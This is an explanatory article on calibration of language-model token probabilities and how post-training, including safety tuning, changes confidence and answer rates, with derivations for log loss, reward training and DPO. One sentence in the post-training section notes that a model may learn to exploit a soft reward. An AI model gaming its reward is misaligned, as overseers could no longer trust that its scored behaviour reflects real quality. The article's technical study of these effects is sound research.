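# Calibration of token probabilities in large language models, and the trade-off between accuracy and answer rate after safety tuning

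## What token probabilities, calibration and answer rates are

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model picks one. When the next token determines the answer to a question, its probability also measures the model's confidence in that answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the answers to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 70%, 70% are correct.

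Developers build a large language model in two phases. They first train it to predict text, which yields a base model, and then train it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline harmful requests. The second phase, post-training, usually leaves token probabilities too high. It also changes how many questions the model answers, which affects what an accuracy score means. A model that declines every hard question can be right nearly every time it answers and still have a low total of correct answers. It is harder to determine how much of either effect comes from safety training and how much from post-training in general, because the answer depends heavily on the details of measurement.

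### From raw scores to probabilities

The network's direct output is a list of raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model reads a question with four options, and its logits for the letters A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 11.48, gives probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Dividing all four by 2 before the softmax lowers the probability of A from 64% to 46% but keeps the options in the same order. The divisor is called the temperature, and temperature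 scaling means choosing it so that confidence matches accuracy. Some interfaces return the logarithm of a token probability, called the "logprob", which for 64% is about −0.44.

Researchers who test models on multiple-choice questions often end the prompt with "Answer:", take the logits of the option letters, and apply the softmax to those letters alone. This method is quick and needs no human grader, but it discards the probability the model gave to all other tokens, including the first word of "I don't know" or of a refusal. Because the model cannot decline, its answer rate in such a test is always 100%, even if it would have declined the same questions in conversation.

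The results depend on small details of the procedure. Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "D" and "D" with a space in front, and evaluators have not agreed on which token's probability to read. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models and found that the choice alone changed accuracy by as much as 11%. It also changed which model ranked first on MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects.

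### The probability of a longer answer

Most answers run to several tokens. The model's probability for a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the question and on the tokens already written:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each token probability is at most 1, so their product shrinks as the answer grows. Ten tokens at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. *MARS* (2024), a study of how to score generated answers, describes the usual correction for length, which is to take the *T*-th root of the product, where *T* is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 90% in both cases, but the resulting scores no longer form a probability distribution.

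Some researchers use the ordinary average instead, which can be much higher when one token has a low probability. Four tokens at 99% and one at 10% have an ordinary average of 81% and a geometric mean of 63%. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) favours the geometric mean partly because very high token probabilities affect it less, which lowers the risk of overconfidence.

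A sequence probability applies to one exact wording, so it isn't quite what a user wants when the same correct answer can be worded in many ways that divide the probability among them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They avoided this problem by listing lettered options in the prompt, so that each answer corresponds to a single token. Much of the cleanest evidence on calibration comes from tests in this format, which gives the model no option to decline.

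When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning may almost completely determine the final answer. The answer tokens can then have probabilities near 100% even when the reasoning contains a mistake.

### Calibration and how to measure it

The standard definition of calibration comes from work on image and document classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, a fraction *p* of the predictions made with that confidence are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 are expected to be correct. Calibration is a property of the whole set of predictions and does not identify which individual predictions are wrong.

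A reliability diagram groups a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model is overconfident, as when answers given with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, and a point above it means the model is underconfident. The diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a large dip at the low-confidence end may come from only a few questions. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes two reliability diagrams, one from before post-training and one from after.

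Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*N* is the number of answers and *B*<sub>m</sub> is the set of answers in bin *m*. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, all ten fall into one bin, the gap is |0.7 − 0.9|, and the ECE is 0.2. If it gives ten more answers at 60% confidence and six are right, the second bin has no gap. Each bin has half the weight, so the ECE falls to 0.1. Some papers report ECE as a percentage, which would make these values 20 and 10.

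The result depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose eight of the second ten answers, given at 60% confidence, had been right instead of six. With separate bins, each group is off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. If all twenty answers share one bin from 50% to 100%, the average confidence is 75% and 15 of the 20 are right, so the ECE is zero. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions into each of ten bins, while many others use ten bins of equal width. The effect can be small in practice. When Kim and Kang (2026) compared two kinds of confidence score in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, changing the ECE estimator changed the difference between them by only 0.005 to 0.027.

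ECE has a worse flaw, which no choice of bins cures. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% to every answer has an ECE of zero. Its confidence is honest on average and useless for deciding which answers to trust. Researchers therefore often report two other measures. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

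$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that the Brier score, unlike ECE, is a proper scoring rule: a model gets its best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when it separates correct from wrong answers perfectly.

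Three imaginary models show how the measures differ. Each answers ten open questions and gets seven right.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten answers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on all ten answers | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the seven right answers, 10% on the three wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The second model has the best ECE of the three, but the third would be more useful to anyone who had to act on the answers. AUROC has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Raising them all by the same amount could make a model badly overconfident without changing its AUROC. This matters for any claim that post-training "destroys" calibration. If ECE gets worse but AUROC holds steady, the confidences still carry information about which answers are doubtful, and rescaling them may restore calibration.

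How a researcher computes a confidence score can affect calibration as much as the choice of model does. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small post-trained model from Meta, on a hard set of arithmetic word problems, where it was right 35% of the time. Averaging the probabilities of the answer tokens gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.62. Averaging over the entire response, including the reasoning, lowered the ECE to 0.46, and taking the geometric mean over the entire response lowered it to 0.32. On an easier set, the geometric mean did worse than the ordinary average (0.12 against 0.05), so neither method is always better. With ordinary averages, using the entire response gave a lower ECE than using only the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

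### Confidence in words

A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". The model generates this statement as ordinary tokens, and the stated 80% need not match the probability the softmax gave to the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Users and other programs mostly see only the text, not the token probabilities, so they rely on the stated confidence.

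A third approach is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used this method on OpenAI's models of the time and also asked the models to state their confidence. The models' stated confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy. But when o1-preview, the best calibrated of the models, was asked each question 100 times, the frequency of its most common answer roughly matched that answer's accuracy.

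Comparisons between token probability and stated confidence are sensitive to the prompt, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang fixed the answers of five post-trained open models on four question sets and varied only the preceding text. When that text was the bare question, the mean token score was 0.149, and the models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 settings. When it was the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the mean score was 0.732, and the models looked overconfident in all 20. The scores also ranked the answers differently, and the average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The shift was weaker in the base versions of the models. A study that compares a model before and after post-training needs to choose its prompts carefully, especially because post-trained models are trained to use a chat format and base models are not.

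### The stages of post-training

Post-training has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, using the same next-token objective as before, so it learns to imitate the answers. Preference tuning then trains the model to favour responses that people, or a stand-in for them, prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model on human comparisons, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs, and the result is the reward.

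The order of the training stages varies. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them useful for experiments. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main models went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, while a side branch called RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RLVR. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days the largest model needed. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that has eight stages and puts RLHF last. It explains that a model may learn to exploit a soft reward, and that training on one for less time gives it less opportunity to do so.

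Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline or otherwise handle harmful requests. Developers usually spread it through these stages as a portion of the data. In SFT, the safety data pairs harmful prompts with refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a safety share of about 5% is often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. In DPO, the refusal is the chosen response and a compliant answer is the rejected one. Index SLM, a small model, was trained this way, with refusals it wrote itself rather than a collection written by people, according to its technical report (2026). Olmo 3 has safety data in both stages. One of its several safety datasets, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 examples for SFT and 2,203 for DPO, according to a breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). In total, SFT uses about 2.1 million examples and DPO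 about 150,000.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers to the harmful requests in a test called SORRY-Bench. The rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% after SFT in the branch trained for ordinary conversation. DPO raised it somewhat, and it was 3.9% after the final stage. Most of the drop came in the same step that taught the model to answer in a chat format and follow instructions, so a change in calibration between the base model and the SFT model cannot be attributed to safety data without an experiment that varies only that data. A model can also go through heavy post-training with no dedicated safety portion. In the Amazon recipe, Chang and colleagues sort their nine million SFT examples into six categories, from mathematics to general chat, and safety is not one of them,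 though the public chat data may well contain some refusals.

### Abstention, safety refusal and the three rates

Abstention means declining a question because the model lacks the knowledge to answer or is uncertain, while a safety refusal means declining because the request is judged harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using pairs of near-identical prompts. One template asks for someone's phone number. If the person is fictional, the model should abstain because no number exists, but if the person is real and the number is private, the reason to decline is potential harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) makes a similar distinction between refusals due to a lack of skill or information and refusals based on rules or law.

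Researchers in the field use "abstention" more loosely. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies it to every refusal to answer, whether the question is unanswerable, the model's confidence is too low or the request conflicts with human values. This broad definition suits someone building a system that must handle all three cases, but it is awkward for studying the effects of safety tuning, because it groups refusals caused by low confidence with refusals of dangerous questions, even though a model can be certain of the answer to a dangerous question.

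Three numbers describe the outcome of a test, whatever the model's reason for declining to answer. The answer rate, which research papers call coverage, is the share of questions the model answers. Overall accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly. Accuracy when answering, or selective accuracy, is the share of its answers that are correct. Overall accuracy equals the answer rate multiplied by accuracy when answering.

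Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions whose grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.0% of the questions and got 38.2% of the total right, which is 38.6% of those it answered. (The paper gives this last figure as 38.0%, evidently a slip, since accuracy on the questions answered cannot be lower than overall accuracy.) Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 65.0% and got 28.9% of the total right, or 44.5% of those it answered. GPT-4o was therefore about nine points ahead in overall accuracy but about six points behind in accuracy on the questions answered. Ranking models by overall accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a correct guess raises the score and a wrong one counts the same as not answering.

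The "not attempted" label does not record why a model declined to answer. The version of the grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) uses the same letter for not knowing, refusing and being too vague. The reason can be unclear even on trivia, where few questions could count as dangerous. For example, one sample question in the SimpleQA paper asks for the full name of the woman a British linguist married in 1985. A model might decline because it lacks the answer or because it treats the name as private.

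The wording of a response does not always show why the model refused. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models gave for refusing requests and found that 23% of refusals gave no reason. For GPT-4o the figure was 92%. In a further 2% of cases, the model returned no reply because a separate safety filter had blocked the request.

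## Why pre-training calibrates token probabilities and reward training sharpens them

Pre-training scores a language model only on predicting the next token of existing text. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the network to reduce this loss. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave that token a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. This "log loss" pushes probability towards the right token and also determines how much probability is best when the next token is uncertain.

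### Log loss as a proper scoring rule

Suppose that "Paris" follows a certain phrase in 70% of the texts where the phrase occurs, and "Lyon" follows it in the other 30%. A model's average loss is lowest, at 0.611, when its probabilities match these frequencies. If it gives "Paris" 60% and "Lyon" 40%, the average loss is 0.632. With "Paris" at 90% the loss is 0.765, and at 99% it is 1.389. At 100% the loss is infinite, because the model gives "Lyon" a probability of zero although it sometimes occurs.

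The same holds for any number of tokens. If the true frequencies are *q* and the model's probabilities are *p*, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k + \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first part depends only on the text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Gibbs' inequality states that it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The proof takes one line. Since log *x* is at most *x* − 1,

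$$\sum_k q_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} \le \sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k p_k - \sum_k q_k = 0$$

Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but many other plausible rules are not. If the loss were 1 minus the probability of the right token, the average loss in the example would be 0.7 − 0.4*p*, and the model would minimize it by giving "Paris" 100%.

Pre-training matches token probabilities to how often claims appear in text, which can differ from how often they are true. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, mentions a misconception that half of people believe. A perfect predictor of what people write might repeat it half the time. Calibration on factual questions therefore also requires that text resembling the prompt, such as a quiz with its answers, is usually right.

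No real model reaches the minimum of the loss, so the argument needs a weaker condition. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its final predictions would reduce the loss by much. A model can meet this condition and still get many questions wrong. For example, if it assigns 40% to its answers on some group of questions and is right on 40% of them, adjusting that number will not reduce the loss.

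### From single tokens to whole answers

When the answer is a single letter, the token probability is the confidence, and the argument applies directly. It is harder to apply to free-form answers. The losses on an answer's tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so a model at the true minimum of the loss would also have correct probabilities for entire answers, and for all wordings of an answer taken together. But a model that falls short of the minimum could be calibrated on tokens and miscalibrated on meanings. The network does not output the total probability of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and the training objective has no term for it.

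Even so, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that base models can often be expected to be calibrated on the meanings of their answers. To measure this, they sample many answers to each question from a model and group those that mean the same thing. The share of samples in the largest group is the model's "semantic confidence". The model is semantically calibrated if, across questions, this confidence matches how often the largest group agrees with the reference answer.

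Their argument is that pre-training should not leave "easy wins" on the table. Take all the questions on which a model's semantic confidence is *c*, and suppose its leading answer is right in a fraction *a* of them. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by *e*<sup>τ</sup> and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The average loss per question changes by

$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau$$

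At τ = 0 the slope of this function is *c* − *a*, so a small negative τ lowers the loss when confidence exceeds accuracy. If the two are equal, no τ lowers it. With *c* at 70% and *a* at 60%, the best choice is τ = −0.44, which brings the confidence down to exactly 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment would lower its loss, where τ can differ between confidence levels.

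That theorem holds for any model. Applying it to the base models that developers train takes two further steps, for which Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only weaker statements. The first is to assume that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. The second is to establish when this adjustment is easy to learn. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, the network has to start shifting probability at the first token, which may be an "It" or a "The" that could lead to any city. It can do that only if it can estimate, before generating anything, how its own answers will be distributed. If that estimate is available at every point in the answer, a small circuit added to the network can make the adjustment. The estimate concerns only the model's own output, so it does not require the correct answer.

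By this reasoning, calibration should fail when a base model reasons step by step through a hard mathematical problem, because the model usually cannot predict its final answer at the start. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because none of these minimises log loss on text. Nor does it predict that models will be overconfident after such training.

The test covered open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in over 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. Two of the question sets were mathematical and two were factual, including SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the researchers drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even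 models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family with a model from each training stage, the DPO model was clearly worse calibrated than the base and SFT models.

Base models that reasoned step by step were also poorly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. On the school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, yet it often made up only a modest share of the samples. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, which rules out mathematics itself as the cause.

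Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the original model's final answers. Where this distribution was easy to learn, the original model was well calibrated. It was hard to learn, and calibration was poor, when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. The correlation supports the mechanism but does not rule out others, since it rests on only 15 data points, all from one model family and one set of school mathematics problems.

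The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. They also suggest that base language models are better calibrated than many image classifiers, including the overconfident ones in Guo and colleagues' study, because of when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the held-out loss has begun to rise.

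Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also uses log loss, so its optimum still matches the frequencies in its training data, but that data is a much smaller and more carefully selected set of example answers. If the people who wrote the answers looked everything up, the text contains none of the errors the model will make by itself. Repeated passes over a small dataset can also lower the training loss while the held-out loss rises, and then the conditions of the theorem no longer hold. Using a proper loss therefore doesn't guarantee that SFT preserves calibration on factual questions, but it makes this more likely than with methods that drop the loss altogether.

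### The optimum of reward training

Reward training (RLHF and RLVR) scores only the response, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 30% or 99%.

The standard objective combines the expected reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, which is usually the model as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

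Here π(*y*) is the probability that the new model gives to response *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward, and the second sum is the KL divergence again. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

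The solution takes only a little algebra. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total *Z* makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

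The objective then equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and by Gibbs' inequality the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so the tilted distribution π\* is the best policy in reward training. The same inequality makes the true frequencies the best predictions in pre-training. Under π\*, each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

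Suppose the starting model gives the four options of a question calibrated probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the reward for each option equals its chance of being right. A program that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would give this reward on average, over many questions that look alike to the model. The calculation below uses β = 0.2.

| Option | Starting probability, also its chance of being right | Factor *e*<sup>r/β</sup> | Product | After reward training | After dividing by temperature 2.5 |
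|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 20.09 | 12.05 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.20 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Reward training raises the probability the model gives option A from 60% to 93%, although A's chance of being right is still 60%. A reliability diagram would show that the model is overconfident, but its sampled answers are right more often. The starting model picks A 60% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases, picks B 20% of the time and is right in 20% of those, and so on, for a total accuracy of 42%. After reward training, the same sum gives 57%.

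The size of β determines how far this goes.

| β | Probability of option A | Share of sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 60% | 42% |
| 1 | 70% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 60% |

Accuracy cannot rise above 60%, because always choosing A is the best policy available. The model approaches that limit only as its probability for A approaches 100%. Sampling from calibrated probabilities is a poor way to answer questions. For instance, Rafailov and colleagues want a model to be aware of the misconception that half of people believe without asserting it in half of its replies. Reward training therefore sharpens the probabilities for a good reason, but this makes them unreliable as a measure of what the model believes. This happens even when the reward measures correctness perfectly, as it does in the 60% example.

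### What a single temperature can undo

The last column of the first table shows the effect of temperature scaling. Dividing the logits by 2.5, the temperature Kadavath and colleagues used to recalibrate an Anthropic model after RLHF, brings option A back to 61%. The agreement with Anthropic's temperature is not evidence for the theory, because a different β would have required a different temperature.

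If the reward is a linear function of the logarithms of the starting probabilities, with the same slope *s* for every option and every question, a single temperature restores those probabilities exactly. The tilt then raises each probability to the power 1 + *s*/β before rescaling, and dividing the logits by 1 + *s*/β reverses it. In the example, the reward is linear in the probability itself, so the correction is only approximate. Restoring the original ratio between A and B would take a temperature of 2.82, while restoring the ratio between B and C would take 1.72. A temperature of 2.5 still works fairly well on other questions with the same reward and the same β. If the leading option starts at 40%, with the others at 30%, 20% and 10%, training raises it to 59% and the temperature brings it back to 39%. If it starts at 90%, with the others at 5%, 3% and 2%, it is at 88% after training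 and the temperature correction.

Temperature scaling fails if training sharpened the probabilities on some kinds of question but not on others. On a question where the probabilities are still 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the leading option to 38% and makes the model badly underconfident. A temperature fitted to a mixture of the two kinds would be wrong for both.

Temperature scaling also fails when the reward follows something other than correctness. Suppose option B has a 20% chance of being right but earns a reward of 0.9 because raters like how it sounds. Training then gives B 59% and A 40%. Temperature never changes the order of the options, so no temperature can put A back ahead of B. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues which found that reward models often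 favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. A model trained on such rewards is overconfident partly because the reward was wrong, and correcting that would require knowing which answers the reward had wrongly favoured.

### The margin in direct preference optimization

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a rater prefers response *y*<sub>w</sub> to response *y*<sub>l</sub> is σ(*r*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*y*<sub>l</sub>)). The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−u</sup>) turns any number into a probability. Solving the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward gives

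$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The awkward term β log *Z* is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore write the loss for a labelled pair in terms of the model's own probabilities:

$$L = -\log\sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

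The quantity *u* is the margin. It is zero when training starts and grows as the preferred response gains on the rejected one. The derivative of −log σ(*u*) is −σ(−*u*), so the gradient with respect to the network's weights θ is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l)\bigr]$$

Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with a strength of βσ(−*u*), where *u* is the margin. The factor σ(−*u*) is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2, and 0.007 at 5. It never reaches zero, so for a pair that always carries the same label, a larger margin always means a lower loss.

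*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers the extreme case in which raters always prefer one response. The Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy gives the other response a probability of zero however large β is, so the penalty that should hold the model near its starting point has no effect on that pair. Preferences can look unanimous in the data even when people disagree. If 80% of people would prefer the first response and a developer asks three of them, all three will choose it 51% of the time. If each pair has only one label, which is common, every pair looks unanimous.

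RLHF is less prone to this problem. Its reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit unanimous labels exactly, but in practice developers regularise it, which keeps the rewards finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this imperfect fit keeps the final policy near the reference model, and that DPO lacks this protection because it skips the reward model. Stopping training early also limits the margin, whose growth soon becomes very slow because the slope of the loss shrinks exponentially as the margin increases. If each step moves the margin in proportion to the slope, the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as much training adds only about 2.3 to it.

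### From margins to token probabilities

The slope is never zero, but this alone does not show that DPO drives token probabilities towards 100%. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that it does in *The Alignment Paradox*, in a theorem about facts that the model never learned. They infer from the slope that the margin grows without limit, and from the margin that the gap between the two highest logits does too, so that the model becomes certain of its next token. Both inferences need further conditions.

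The first fails when labels disagree. Let η be the share of raters who prefer the first response. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the optimum for this case. The expected loss is −η log σ(*u*) − (1 − η) log σ(−*u*), and its derivative is σ(*u*) − η. The derivative is zero at

$$u^* = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. The best margin is 1.39 if 80% of raters agree and 4.60 if 99% agree. Random labelling errors lower the best margin. If a tenth of the labels are flipped, 99% agreement looks like 89%, and the best margin falls from 4.60 to 2.11.

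At this optimum σ(*u*) equals η, so the margin correctly indicates how often raters prefer the first response. DPO's loss is a log loss, and a proper scoring rule, for the rater's choice, but it does not guarantee calibrated probabilities about which answer is correct.

Mixed labels keep the margin finite, but the model can still become severely overconfident on short answers that compete mainly with each other. Because the margin includes the factor β, training multiplies the odds between the two responses by (η/(1 − η))<sup>1/β</sup>. With 80% agreement and β at 0.2, that is 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024. For the single letters A and B in the earlier example, odds of 3 to 1 would become about 3,000 to 1.

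The second inference has a different problem, because the margin compares only two responses and doesn't measure the rest of the distribution. Suppose each response has a probability of 20% and other answers share the remaining 60%. Training could lower the preferred response to 10% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The ratio between them would rise from 1 to 100, which lowers the DPO loss, even though the preferred response would be half as likely as before. If both responses are very improbable, as in Huang and colleagues' theorem, driving the rejected one's probability to zero makes the margin infinite but can leave the model's most likely tokens almost unchanged.

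In practice, DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected response less likely, according to several analyses summarised in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). According to one analysis, this is inevitable because any change to a model lowers the average log-probability of text sampled from its earlier version. By Gibbs' inequality, that is true of the samples as a whole, but preferred responses are a selected subset, so their probability is likely, but not certain, to fall.

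In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured how training on a public set of Anthropic preference data changed the log-probabilities of responses in Pythia-410M, a small open model. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected responses by 26.35 and that of the preferred ones by 11.90. The gap between the two widened by 14.45, even though the preferred responses became roughly 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 27.55, and only that of the model's own most likely output rose, by 5.85.

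That last figure suggests that DPO can make tokens overconfident through a mechanism that does not depend on the size of the margin. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this mechanism the "squeezing effect" and shows that when training pushes an output down, most of the lost probability goes to whichever output was already the most likely. This happens because, with a softmax, a gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one option also raises the logits of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most.

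If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one with a step size of 1, the logits of the first three rise by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09, and that of the last falls by 0.99. The new probabilities are 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains eight percentage points, mostly from the two middle tokens, which no rater had rejected. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences, and to reinforcement learning that penalises unlikely responses.

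Squeezing depends on details that the DPO loss does not determine. It raises the probability of whatever the model already favoured, whether or not that was correct, and it is strongest when training keeps pushing down responses that are already improbable. Changes to the loss can largely prevent it. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, two existing variants of DPO changed the log-probability of preferred responses by only about 1 in either direction, compared with a fall of 11.90 under the standard loss.

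According to Huang and colleagues, the network can also widen the margin by scaling up its final logits. This would raise token confidence, and it is the only kind of damage that a single temperature reverses exactly. But scaling cannot separate two single-token answers with equal logits, because the logits stay equal when multiplied by the same factor. The theorem assumes that the two responses start out about equally improbable, so something else would have to separate them first.

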